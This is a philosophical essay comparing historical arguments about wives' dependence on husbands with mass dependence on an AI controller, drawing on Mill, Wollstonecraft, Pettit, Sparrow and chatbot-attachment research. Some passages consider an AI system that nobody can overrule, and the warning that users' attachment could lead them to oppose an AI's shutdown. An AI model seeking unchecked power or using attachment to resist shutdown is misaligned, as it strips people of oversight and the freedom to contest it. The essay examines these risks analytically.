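# Differences between dependence on a husband and mass dependence on an AI controller

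## The argument from marriage and what it would take to carry it over to AI

The character argument holds that depending on another person's will makes people servile and cunning, that having such power over others makes a person arrogant, and that kindness on the stronger side prevents neither. The best-known versions concern marriage. Mary Wollstonecraft, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), and John Stuart Mill, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), both held that English wives lived in this kind of dependence and that it damaged both husband and wife.

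Some philosophers now worry about dependence on a far larger scale, with a whole population at the mercy of whoever controls very powerful AI, or of an AI system itself. Such a controller would not live with the people it ruled, might never learn their names, and might not care for praise. Some of these differences could undermine the comparison with marriage, and others might not matter. The way to tell is to break the argument from marriage into its causes and see which of them each difference removes.

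### What dependence did to wives

Under English common law as Mill described it, a wife vowed obedience for life and the law held her to it. Any property she acquired immediately became her husband's, and the children were legally his. If she left him, she could take neither the children nor her belongings, and he could force her to come back. The courts granted a legal separation only for desertion or extreme cruelty. Nearly eighty years earlier, Wollstonecraft had written that the law made one unit of man and wife, treated only the man as responsible, and so reduced the woman to "a mere cypher".

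Mill specified that he was describing the wife's legal position, not her usual treatment. He thought that many couples, probably a great majority in the higher classes, lived in the spirit of equals. But even such a wife had her freedom only until her husband changed his mind, and "no freedom is worth much when held on so precarious a tenure".

Wollstonecraft wrote that while women depend absolutely on their husbands, "they will be cunning, mean, and selfish". She attributed these traits to dependence rather than to nature. People denied legitimate power still want some say over their own lives, and they get it indirectly. A wife who has no right to money or a say in decisions can still charm her husband into granting them, and the more her comfort depends on his mood, the more she attends to it. Wollstonecraft thought that making it "the mighty business of female life" to please left little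 room for conscience, since a person without rights has no real duties and a person who owns nothing cannot be generous. She also thought dependence harmed the husband. In the book's dedication, she told the French statesman Talleyrand that slavery has the constant effect of "degrading the master and the abject dependent".

Mill observed that each woman lived under the eye of one of the masters, with no means of combining with other women against him and every reason to seek his favour and avoid offending him. He called this "a chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined". Because the law gave a wife no rights of her own, it also set no limit on what she might try to get, and in practice her share was whatever she could contrive to obtain. One way to obtain it was to have no will but her husband's, or to persuade him that she had none, and to make it her life's business "to work upon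 his sentiments". Mill thought this often worked too well, and that wives swayed their husbands in matters the wives had never had the chance to understand. But he did not consider influence a substitute for freedom, and compared the wife to a sultan's favourite slave, who has slaves under her but is still a slave.

Mill's most persuasive observation is that authority and subordination prevent complete openness, even when there is true affection on both sides. Even upright people fear losing a superior's good opinion so much that, without meaning to, they show the side the superior likes to see. He pointed to fathers who love their sons and are loved by them, yet know less about their sons' characters than the sons' friends do.

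Mill never denied that there were plenty of good husbands, but he replied that laws have to suit bad men as well. He also observed that a wife's one means of self-defence, making herself disagreeable, worked best against gentle husbands and hardly at all against brutal ones. Much the same should hold for charm. A kind master is easier to influence than a cold one, so his dependants may well have more reason to try.

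Neither writer had evidence beyond observation, and Mill came close to admitting it. He complained that hardly any subject of such importance had been studied so little as the formation of character, and that nobody could yet offer more than conjecture about the differences between the sexes. He was criticizing people who claimed to know women's nature, but his criticism also applies to confident claims about the effects of dependence. Schooling, rather than dependence, may have done the damage. Parents and teachers trained girls from their earliest years to yield and to please, and Wollstonecraft herself blamed a false system of education. Mill's answer was that the dependence explained the schooling. Since everything a woman could hope for reached her through a man, he thought it would have been a miracle if attractiveness to men had not become "the polar star of feminine education". That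 seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that the full effect he described took an upbringing to produce. Adults who came under a controller's power late in life would not have been brought up that way.

In her closing pages, Wollstonecraft applied the argument to one case outside marriage, that of the religious dissenters. These were Protestants who did not belong to the Church of England and faced legal disabilities as a result. They too had a reputation for cunning, for fussing over how they were seen, and for getting small ends by "a complication of little contrivances", and she attributed this to the same cause. The evidence is thin, because she relied on a stock caricature and granted that many individual dissenters did not fit it. Still, it shows that she never thought the mechanism depended on sex or love. Her dissenters also differed from her wives in a way that matters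 for a large population. They had no single master to charm, and she thought oppression had taught them mostly caution and concealment, and little fawning.

### Unfreedom is one complaint and spoiled character is another

Wollstonecraft and Mill complained both that a dependent wife is unfree and that dependence makes her and her husband worse people. When the master is not a husband, one complaint can hold without the other.

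Philosophers now usually state the first complaint in terms of domination, which means being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent uses it. The definition comes from the republican tradition in political thought, which goes back to Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Pettit (2026), *Domination and Subordination*, by the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading living exponent, gives the example of an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker say anything at election time. Pettit argues that the worker then has latitude but not liberty, because the speech still depends on the employer's will. He defines interference as removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these, so it includes deception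 as well as force. He counts domination as clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, which include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house and making contracts.

Domination in this sense depends on the power somebody has over a person, whether or not anyone feels it. Pettit says that a person who learns only afterwards that somebody had such power over them was unfree all along, even if they were never afraid. People who know about the power are likely to be fearful and deferential, but not certain to be. A courageous person may defy a master, and a free person may defer to somebody out of timidity or a wish for affection or patronage. So servility is not a reliable guide to whether someone is dominated.

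In one passage, Mill states the unfreedom complaint without mentioning character. He wrote that a grown man placed under a tutor would object even if the tutor managed his interests faultlessly. For Mill, the man's exclusion from the deciding authority is the greatest grievance of all, and it makes it unnecessary to ask about mismanagement.

The character complaint is different in kind. It is a prediction about what people will do and what they will turn into, and facts about the controller can falsify it. Suppose a controller allots housing by lottery and could, at any moment, decide to do it some other way. The residents are dominated from the start. They have nothing to gain by flattering anybody until the controller drops the lottery. Someone who concludes that nobody would bother to please a controller like this has answered the character complaint and left the other exactly where it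 was. (Mill had a further worry, that people whose affairs are managed for them lose the capacity to think and act, and it does not require anyone to please anyone.)

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, holds that the deeper wrong in slavery and servitude was subordination, meaning that one person ranks as another's inferior. This view would be much harder to apply to AI, because Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can stand in that relation. He considers it a category mistake to call somebody the inferior of a collective body, and presumably the same would go for a machine. If he is right, people ruled by an AI dictator, rather than by a human dictator using AI, would still be dominated, but they would escape one of the things that made a wife's position objectionable.

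### Who the controller might be

"Controller" here means whoever holds unchecked power, through AI, over things a population needs. The controller could be one person, such as a head of state or the owner of a company, whose orders AI systems carry out; a small group, such as a cabinet, a board of directors, or a few engineers with the right access; or an AI system that nobody can overrule. A single person has moods and vanity, like a husband. So do the members of a group, but a dependant may have to please several people who disagree, or choose one to please and hope that is enough. Whether an AI system has anything comparable is an open question, and how far the argument from marriage applies to an AI controller depends heavily on the answer.

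Pettit's framework covers all of these, with some qualifications. For Pettit, a group dominates when it can act as an agent, meaning that it can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances change, guided by its picture of them. Strangers who merely might band together do not dominate anyone. An agent in this sense does not need feelings, so an AI system could qualify. But Pettit adds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power to interfere. An automated benefits program with no grasp of its own position would presumably fail that test, and the power would then lie with the people who run it.

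*Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), by Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, is the most direct attempt to apply republican ideas to an AI ruler. Sparrow starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance, and with luck the machines might keep people as pets. Many who take that danger seriously have worked on what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence, a machine far better than humans at nearly everything, goes on caring about human interests. Sparrow argues that solving this problem would not be enough.

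Sparrow argues that people under a power are free only if they can contest its use and, if they remain unconvinced, stop it. Citizens can in the end overthrow a government, but the writers who fear superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. People would then be safe only as long as the machine did not want to harm them, as they would be under a benevolent dictator. Even if the machine asked people what they wanted and then did it, they would have no way to restrain it if it stopped doing so. Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even under a machine guaranteed never to want to act against humanity, because it could do so if it did want to, though he admits that this case strains republican intuitions. Only a machine that was *unable* to act against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence.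 If the risk of superintelligence is real, he concludes, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

All of that concerns unfreedom. Sparrow makes the complaint about character in a few lines, predicting of the AI that "we will have a strong incentive to pander to it". Dogs and cats try to please their owners so that they will be fed, and people might try to please an AI to make it less likely to turn on them. He later says that anyone who has been at the mercy of another person's whims, including "many women and many employees", knows what it is to anticipate that person's wishes and dread their displeasure. People dependent on an AI would be in the same position as the wife Mill describes, with the AI in place of the husband.

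The appeal to experience is fair evidence about human masters, but it does not show that people would pander to a superintelligence. Sparrow's main argument does not show this either, because being dominated does not by itself give anyone a reason to pander. A woman watches her husband's temper because he notices what she does and because what she does affects his temper. Sparrow would need both to be true of the machine, or at least for people to believe that they were, and he does not argue for either. His conclusion about freedom does not depend on his prediction about pandering, but the prediction needs a mechanism to support it.

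### The causes, one by one

Taken apart, the character argument has six steps.

1. *Discretion over a vital interest.* The controller can give or withhold something the dependant badly needs, and decides as it likes instead of by a fixed rule.
2. *Visibility.* There is a real chance that the controller notices what this particular dependant does.
3. *Responsiveness.* Being pleased or displeased changes the controller's decision.
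4. *A gain from pleasing.* The favour a dependant can expect is worth more than the trouble of winning it.
5. *Habit and upbringing.* People keep up the behaviour for years and teach it to their children, until it has become part of who they are.
6. *Corruption of the master.* Living among people who agree and give way, the controller comes to regard this as its due.

The incentive to please a controller depends more on the controller's discretion than on the size of the stake. An old person may live entirely on a state pension, but if a statute fixes the amount and the date, there is no point in charming the clerk. No rule fixed what a wife should have, so every comfort was open to negotiation with the one person who could grant it. Her husband could also observe her very closely, and he was usually at least somewhat open to persuasion. Mill thought that husbands wanted their wives' affection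 and not just their obedience, which would further raise the reward for pleasing them.

The steps depend on one another to different degrees. If the controller cannot be swayed and everyone knows it, people gain nothing by pleasing it and so do not acquire the habit. The corruption of the master depends less on the other steps. It requires people to give way, but their characters need not have changed. Mill observed that almost anyone to whom others yield goes on encroaching until they resist, and a man can encroach on people who privately ridicule him. A master who has come to expect deference may in turn punish its absence, which gives people more reason to please him than before.

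### A small model of the gain from pleasing

Simple arithmetic shows how visibility and responsiveness combine. What follows is an illustration. The numbers are made up, and nobody has measured any of them. Let *S* be the stake, the worth to the dependant of what the controller can grant. Let *v* be visibility, the chance that the controller notices an attempt to please. Let *r* be responsiveness, the amount by which a noticed attempt raises the chance of getting the favour. And let *c* be the cost of the attempt in effort, time and swallowed opinions. Then

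net gain from pleasing = *S* × *v* × *r* − *c*.

A purely self-interested person will try to please when the result is above zero. In all five cases below, the stake is 100 and the cost is 5.

| Controller | Visibility (*v*) | Responsiveness (*r*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Distant ruler | 0.01 | 0.2 | −4.8 |
| Ruler with AI monitoring | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Controller nobody can move | any | 0 | −5 |
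| Controller wrongly believed movable | 0.9 | 0.1 (believed) | 4 (expected) |

A husband has a 90 per cent chance of noticing his wife's effort to please him and, if he does, the effort raises her chance of getting what she wants by 20 percentage points. That expected gain is worth 18 to her, or 13 after subtracting 5 for the effort. Pleasing him can be worthwhile even if he is hard to sway. Mill thought that "feminine blandishments" soon wore off and had little effect on many men at any time. At these odds of being noticed, the effort breaks even if it sways the husband about one time in eighteen when he notices it.

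The distant ruler has the same temperament and the same power over the stake, but only a one per cent chance of noticing any given subject, which reduces the expected benefit of flattering him to 0.2. Flattery takes effort valued at 5, so it would not be worthwhile even if he gave way to every flatterer he noticed, since the expected benefit would then be only 1. This is the best reason for thinking that the argument from marriage applies only within the household. However, pleasing him becomes worthwhile again if the stake rises above 2,500, as it might when a person's life or liberty is in question, or if the gesture takes little enough effort. Hanging the ruler's portrait in a shop window, for example, may take effort valued at less than 0.2.

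If the ruler has an AI system that watches everybody and reports what it sees, visibility returns to 0.9 and the gain returns to 13, the same as for the husband. This happens even though the ruler is no fonder of his subjects and no vainer than before. In the model, the number of subjects protected them only by keeping them out of sight, and monitoring removes that protection. Real monitoring might not work this way, because a system can record an act without bringing it to the notice of anyone whose decision the act could change.

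A controller that cannot be persuaded gives the opposite result. However closely it watches, the expected benefit of flattery is zero, and a dependant who flatters it loses 5. But if dependants wrongly believe that such a controller is slightly open to persuasion, with a responsiveness of 0.1, they will expect a gain of 4 and flatter it, losing 5 each time. Experience should correct them, but it may do so slowly when the controller's reasons are obscure and some flatterers get what they wanted anyway. So a controller's indifference to flattery protects its dependants' characters only if they know about it.

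The same formula applies to fear if *S* is a harm that the controller might inflict and *r* is the amount by which pleasing it, or at least not annoying it, lowers the chance of that harm. When Mill wrote of bribery and intimidation combined, he was in effect saying that wives faced both calculations at once.

### The same behaviour in offices

Economists have studied similar behaviour outside marriage, in organisations. *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1988) uses "influence activities" to mean the time, effort and ingenuity that members of an organisation spend on swaying decision makers, and explains them as rational self-interest. Decision makers need information that only the staff have, and the staff have a personal stake in the decision, so they have a reason to slant what they report. As a result, the organisation makes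 worse decisions and loses hours of productive work.

A companion paper, Milgrom (1988), *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, comes even closer to Wollstonecraft. When changing jobs is costly and managers have discretion, the employees affected by their decisions will waste time trying to influence them. A wife's position was an extreme form of this, since leaving was close to impossible and her husband's discretion covered nearly everything. The economists' account doesn't require affection, training in how to please, or a subordinate who is sly by nature, so it gives good theoretical support for carrying over the behavioural half of the argument. Both papers derive what self-interested people would do under certain conditions, but they do not measure how much flattery goes on in real firms.

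Their remedies match the terms of the formula fairly well. An organisation can limit access to decision makers, which lowers visibility. It can also change its criteria to favour people who do productive work well, so that charm counts for less. Milgrom and Roberts show that an efficiently designed organisation will use both before it turns to financial incentives. Milgrom adds that it should limit discretion itself, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the staff and very little to the organisation. But each of these remedies needs someone who has authority over the manager and wants the wasted effort to stop, as shareholders may. No one had that authority over a husband in his own house, and no one would have it over an unchecked controller. The controller would adopt such rules only if it wanted them, and could drop them later.

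Wollstonecraft's account also differs from the economists' in a way that favours the optimist. In the economists' account, decision makers are open to influence because they lack information. A controller with good enough monitoring might know all it needed about its dependants without asking them, and would then lose this reason to listen to them. Wollstonecraft's husbands were open to influence because they enjoyed it, and better information would not change that. She had little respect for men whom "spaniel-like affection" could gratify, but she thought there were a great many of them.

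### From behaviour to character

The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats each attempt to please as a separate gamble, but a wife faced the same man every day and could learn what worked. It also leaves out rivals. If everyone flatters the controller, flattery no longer distinguishes anyone, and people may have to flatter more just to avoid standing out. The formula includes pride and principle only to the extent that they are counted in the cost.

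Most importantly, it explains conduct but not character. A shop assistant can be charming to rude customers at work and frank at home. For calculated compliments to make a person servile, the behaviour has to carry over into situations where it brings no reward. Wollstonecraft and Mill relied on habit and upbringing to explain this. Mill's remark that an upright person unconsciously shows a superior the side that superior likes to see suggests how it might begin in an adult. The performance may get easier until the performer stops noticing it. That is plausible, but neither writer showed how much pleasing it takes, or for how long.

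In a deliberately harsh comparison of wives with slaves, Mill wrote that hardly any slave is a slave "at all hours and all minutes". Most had a fixed task, and when it was done they had, within limits, some time of their own and a family life into which the master rarely intruded. A wife, he argued, had no such time. How much of a dependant's day the controller can see may therefore matter as much to character as the size of any one favour, but the formula doesn't include it.

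## Whether the argument needs affection between ruler and ruled

Mill wrote that men "do not want solely the obedience of women, they want their sentiments." He thought the masters of all other slaves could rely on fear because they needed only service. A husband, unless he was a brute, wanted a willing slave and a favourite. Fear could not produce one, so in Mill's account men used the whole force of education to bring up women who would submit gladly. A ruler of millions has no obvious reason to shape people's feelings this way. If the damage to wives came from their husbands' wish to be loved, it might not occur under a controller who did not have that wish.

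### What affection does in a marriage

In Mill's account, affection changes a wife's position in four ways, some good for her character and some bad. One is that it gives her husband a motive to shape her mind as well as her conduct. A husband who wants his wife to love him has a reason to care what she thinks, which he would not have if he wanted only his dinner on time.

Affection also makes the husband's power harder to notice. Mill wrote of happy couples that the legal terms of their marriage "do not occur to their thoughts once in a twelve month". Such couples tended to assume that the law did no harm in other people's homes either.

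Affection also restrains a husband's power. Mill listed personal affection that grows with time first among the things that really tempered husbands' authority. He added the couple's common interest in their children and the wife's importance to her husband's daily comfort, which could lead a man capable of feeling to care about her for her own sake.

Affection also gives the wife some influence over her husband. Mill thought that people can sway almost anyone they are close to, partly by asking and partly because their feelings are contagious. A wife can therefore use her husband's fondness to influence him, which is also why doing so can become a habit.

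A controller that does not want love has less reason to train people to give it, and people gain less by charming it. Both changes should be good for their characters. But the controller also has no affection to restrain it from hurting them, so they have more to fear from its displeasure. In the formula for the gain from pleasing, responsiveness to charm falls while the stake may rise. People can also recognise the controller's power over them more easily, which might lead them to resent it and keep their self-respect, or might only make them careful.

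### A ruler who wants only compliance

The case for confining the argument to marriage is strong, and much of it comes from Mill. A ruler of millions wants taxes, order and perhaps labour, but has no use for each subject's private feelings, and no parent would raise a daughter to charm a man she will never meet. Mill observed that people who want power want it most over those they spend their lives with. He also thought that no other dependants' characters had been so thoroughly distorted as women's. Masters had in some respects repressed conquered and enslaved peoples more forcibly, but they generally left alone whatever they did not crush, and it grew according to its own laws. Women, in contrast, received "hot-house and stove cultivation" of the qualities that men enjoyed.

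If that is right, ordinary subjection stunts people, and they develop a talent for pleasing only under a master who wants to be loved. A controller with powerful AI might want even less from its subjects than a king did. Kings needed some goodwill because they relied on people to fight and farm. A controller whose machines did that work could ignore what people felt.

This objection seriously weakens the step of the argument about upbringing, weakens the step about responsiveness less, and affects the rest much less. In Milgrom's account of office politics, employees court their managers without any love on either side, because the managers have discretion over something the employees need. Mill did not think the effect was peculiar to women. He asked his readers to imagine that every young plebeian had grown up aiming only to win the personal favour of some patrician, that the most gifted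 could hope for the best prizes, and that a "wall of brass" shut out every interest that did not centre on the patron. He expected that plebeians and patricians would then have differed as much as women and men did.

Mill's imaginary patrician offers "a share of his personal affections", but the example would work nearly as well if the prizes were housing, medical treatment and permission to travel. A controller could run that competition without caring for anybody, though it would still need a reason to do so. The most likely reason is that willing subjects need less watching than sullen ones. AI makes people easier to watch, which makes their willingness less valuable to the controller, but it also makes them easier to win over, since one system can talk to everybody every day. Nobody can yet say which effect would matter more. Some rulers have also wanted their subjects' love for its own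 sake, as leader cults suggest.

### Telling love apart from power

Some of the behaviour that Wollstonecraft and Mill blamed on power may have had other causes. Pettit allows that people also defer to win affection or patronage, which is not domination. A suitor flatters the woman he hopes to marry, though she has no power over him except to refuse. Husbands and wives with equal rights hide small irritations from each other. Custom could also produce deference, because a girl brought up to please might go on pleasing a husband who had no wish to rule her. If much of a Victorian wife's deference came from love and custom, removing them would remove much of the deference, even if her husband's power stayed the same.

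(Patronage is a harder case than love. The character argument covers anyone who can withhold what a person badly needs, whether or not that counts as interference in Pettit's sense. A patron who controlled all the housing in a city would belong in it.)

Separating the effects of power and affection requires cases of power without affection, and of affection both with and without power. Wollstonecraft's dissenters lived under power without affection and, by her account, seldom fawned. Mill's sons love their fathers and presumably like their friends, yet they show their friends more of themselves. Because both relationships involve affection, it cannot easily explain the difference, but the father's authority can. Age and shared tastes might also explain it, so this evidence is weak, though it is consistent with the example of the dissenters. Power alone seems to make people guarded, but coaxing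 and charm probably require closeness as well.

But love and power may not be independent causes. Mill remarked that people seem capable of their strongest devotion towards those who could crush them and choose not to. Greek and Roman slaves, he wrote, quite commonly died under torture rather than betray their masters. During the Roman civil wars, when the winners published lists of enemies to be killed, people noticed that wives and slaves were heroically faithful and that sons very often were not. He suspected that a good deal of religious gratitude worked the same way. These are anecdotes, and Roman writers may have preferred to describe the faithful slaves. Yet if Mill was even partly right, subjects could come to love a controller that neither loved them nor lived among them, provided it was able to crush them and held back.

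### Attachment to chatbots

A human ruler cannot be close to millions of people, but an AI system can hold a separate conversation with each of them. Several research groups have tested whether people become attached to such systems.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, combining three formats (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject). One measure was emotional dependence, meaning distress at being parted from the chatbot and a sense of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

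Most participants hardly became dependent. Their average dependence was 1.45 after the first week, and they spent only a little over five minutes a day on the task. Those who used the chatbot for longer ended the month more dependent and lonelier, and they socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The effects of the random assignment were small and the opposite of what one might expect. At equal amounts of use, people who had personal conversations were slightly less dependent than people who talked about whatever they liked, and users of the engaging voice were less dependent than users of text.

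In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one end it joked, professed feelings and showed an interest in being the user's friend, and at the other it was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

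On a 100-point scale, the warmer versions raised people's sadness when conversations ended by about 6 points and their sense of being understood by about 10. Reliance on the chatbot and willingness to confide in it rose by less than 3 points each. People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and a more effusive one put them off. Over the month, the warm versions lost most of their advantage in how engaging people found them, while sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the chatbot was used for emotional conversations. A month with a warm chatbot did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

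In their study, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had almost no effect on attachment. Even participants whose chatbot lacked this memory felt that the warm versions were more tailored to them. A husband has to know his wife to be close to her, or at least she would soon notice if he did not. People can apparently feel close to a machine that remembers nothing about them, so a controller would not need to know its dependants to give them this feeling.

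These effects were modest and came from one month of short conversations that the researchers had set. The model was also far smaller than the best of its day. However, nobody's livelihood depended on the model. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was not far below the level that produced the most attachment. A third of their British sample had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, though only 4 per cent did so daily.

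However, neither team set out to measure whether people tried to please the chatbot, which is different from being attached to it. Research on companion apps, which sell an artificial friend or lover, comes closer. Fang and colleagues cite research on one such app, Replika, in which dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) proposes that such products trigger the impulse to look after someone as well as the wish for comfort, which would explain this feeling. Interviewees in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that made their love conditional on the user's investment. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Another interviewee's companion told her that her parents, who did not want her to go to a concert, might not understand how much it meant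 to her.

Mill would have recognised the behaviour of a person who keeps an AI companion pleased in this way. But she gains only the companion's warmth. Her rent and medical care do not depend on it, and she can delete the app, however much that hurts. The interviews show that software can recreate the emotional side of a wife's position for a person who has never met the software's owner, but not what would happen if the same system also decided whether she kept her flat.

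### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users were distraught. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects reactions in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and begged for the choice of going back. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company's reason was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

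The protest used the slogan #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13 per cent expressed a practical need for it, for instance in their work. About 6 per cent expressed both, and roughly two thirds expressed neither. Many users complained instead that OpenAI had taken away their choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered some 57,000 posts and classed 15 per cent as being about personal experiences with GPT-4o, 11 per cent about organising the campaign and 10 per cent about users' rights and the governance of AI. People who post under a protest slogan are not typical users, so these figures do not show how common attachment was among everyone else.

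These users organised, complained in public and talked about their rights. Some were even making their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. On a simple reading of the character argument, they should have become ingratiating instead, because they depended on something that OpenAI could remove whenever it liked, and many of them loved it.

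GPT-4o's users probably reacted this way because they were customers who could cancel, they could find one another easily, and OpenAI had no power to punish them for protesting. The wives Mill described had none of these advantages, so we can learn little from the episode about life under an unchecked controller. But the users felt affection for GPT-4o and anger at OpenAI, which shows that love for a machine need not carry over to the people who own it.

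### Who gains from the attachment

Whether attachment to an AI system serves its controller depends first on whether the system is itself the controller. If it is, the dependant loves the thing that has power over them, as a wife might love her husband. If the controller is a person or a small group, the dependant loves an intermediary, and the controller has to find a way to use that attachment.

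The owner of an AI companion can use it to control people in at least three ways. First, the owner can threaten to take the companion away or change its personality, and the threat is worse the more attached people are. In the exchanges studied in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people who had grown used to a companion's attention suffered when its behaviour changed. Second, users in those exchanges came to treat the companion's judgements and advice as reliable, and an owner who can alter the advice can use it to recommend obedience. Third, the owner may be able to read what people confide. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were comfortable confiding in every version of the chatbot, with an average of 68 on a 100-point scale. People may be franker with a chatbot than the wives Mill described were with their husbands, because it does not feel like an authority. If somebody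 in power can read the conversations, users are giving up the privacy that protected them from a distant ruler. Once they found out, they might start to perform for the chatbot as well.

Users' attachment can also limit what an owner can do. OpenAI wanted to withdraw a product but had to bring it back for a time. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself. Such loyalty would be very useful to an AI controller that people were trying to shut down. It is a nuisance to a human owner as long as users can take their money elsewhere, but an owner who did not need their money could ignore it.

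AI seems able to restore only some of the four things affection does in a marriage. A friendly voice can hide the controller's power and give it an easy way to shape minds, though not necessarily a motive to do so. But the affection is mostly one-sided. A dependant's fondness for a chatbot does not make its owner gentler, and charming the chatbot gives nobody influence over the owner unless the chatbot has some say in the owner's decisions. An AI controller that really cared for people would also restrain itself, but only for as long as it cared, which was Sparrow's complaint. If the controller is a human owner, which is more likely, dependants could be softened by affection without getting the protection that a fond husband gave his wife.

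### Rules against emotional dependence

China has gone furthest in using the law to prevent this kind of attachment. In April 2026, five government agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependency or addiction, or undermine users' relationships with real people. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions.

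*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarizes the rules. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, and tell them how long they have been using the service after every two hours of continuous use. They must let people leave without trying to keep them talking, and give notice before closing a service. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars) even if a breach endangers life or health, though regulators can also order a service to stop.

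The rules respond mostly to concerns about addiction and loneliness, especially among the young. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people. It also reports that three large platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft with statutes in New York and California. Xin argues that the American statutes let users decide what form their relationships with AI take and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China's draft treats users as vulnerable and tries to build values into the product.

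Rules like China's could weaken a company's hold over its users. They bar providers from cultivating dependence and give users a right to an easy exit, which the wives Mill described lacked. But they exclude work assistants and question-answering services. Among the British participants who had turned to AI for company or support, 68 per cent had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The reach of the rules will therefore depend on when regulators decide that an assistant has started to offer emotional interaction. The duty to give notice applies when a provider closes an entire service, so it might not have covered the retirement of one model among several.

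The rules are also designed for cases where the controller is a company, and they protect users from a provider that encourages too much attachment. The list that bans inducing dependency also bans content that incites the overthrow of state power, and state agencies enforce both bans. If the government were the controller and wanted its citizens' sentiments as well as their obedience, citizens would have to rely on it to enforce the rules against itself.

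## One ruler and millions of dependants

Mill compared wives with slaves, serfs and the subjects of kings to explain why men's power over women had outlasted nearly every other kind of rule by force. One reason he gave was that so many people had a stake in it. An absolute monarchy gratified only the king and perhaps his heir, and humiliated everyone else. Slaveholders were a small fraction of their country, but every man, down to the "clodhopper", ruled a wife or expected to. The other reason was that husbands could prevent a revolt more easily than any other masters, since wives lived under close watch, apart from one another, and had strong reasons to seek their husbands' favour.

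Those conditions also make people ingratiating. If wives were exceptional in all these ways, people who share one distant ruler should have less reason to fawn than wives did. A person or small group ruling a population through AI might then damage character less than a husband did.

### What large numbers take away

A husband could observe his wife for much of the day. A king who never slept and did nothing but watch his subjects one at a time could give each of a million people about half a minute a year, or each of ten million about three seconds. Mill noted that a wife was closer to her husband than to any of her fellow subjects. A peasant was closer to other peasants, since he lived among them and might never see the king.

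Distance also makes it safer to complain, because people who complain about a king in a tavern do not have to go home to him. By contrast, Mill observed that courts sent a wife back to live in her husband's power even after finding that he had injured her, which they did to no other victim except a child. Complaining was the surest way to provoke more ill-treatment, so few wives dared to do it, and those who did often begged afterwards for him not to be punished.

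The subjects of one ruler can also combine more easily than wives could, because they share a master and often the same grievances. Each wife had a different husband, and some husbands were kind. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a despot who allowed a free press. A public opinion would form, and sooner or later it would oppose him. If he neither gave way nor crushed it, Mill expected a lasting conflict between one man and a people, which the man would lose. But numbers alone are not enough to win. Mill also thought that rulers who had gained power by force very rarely lost it until the force had passed to the other side, as it did when European nobles faced rich fortified towns and common infantry. If a controller's soldiers were machines, force might never pass to the subjects.

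People also have less reason to seek a king's favour, because he has few favours to give compared with the number of people who might want one. Mill thought that even under the mildest despot, only people with an established reputation could hope that their suggestions would reach anyone in charge. Unlike a wife, who depended on her husband for nearly everything, most subjects ate, made friends and married without the king's help.

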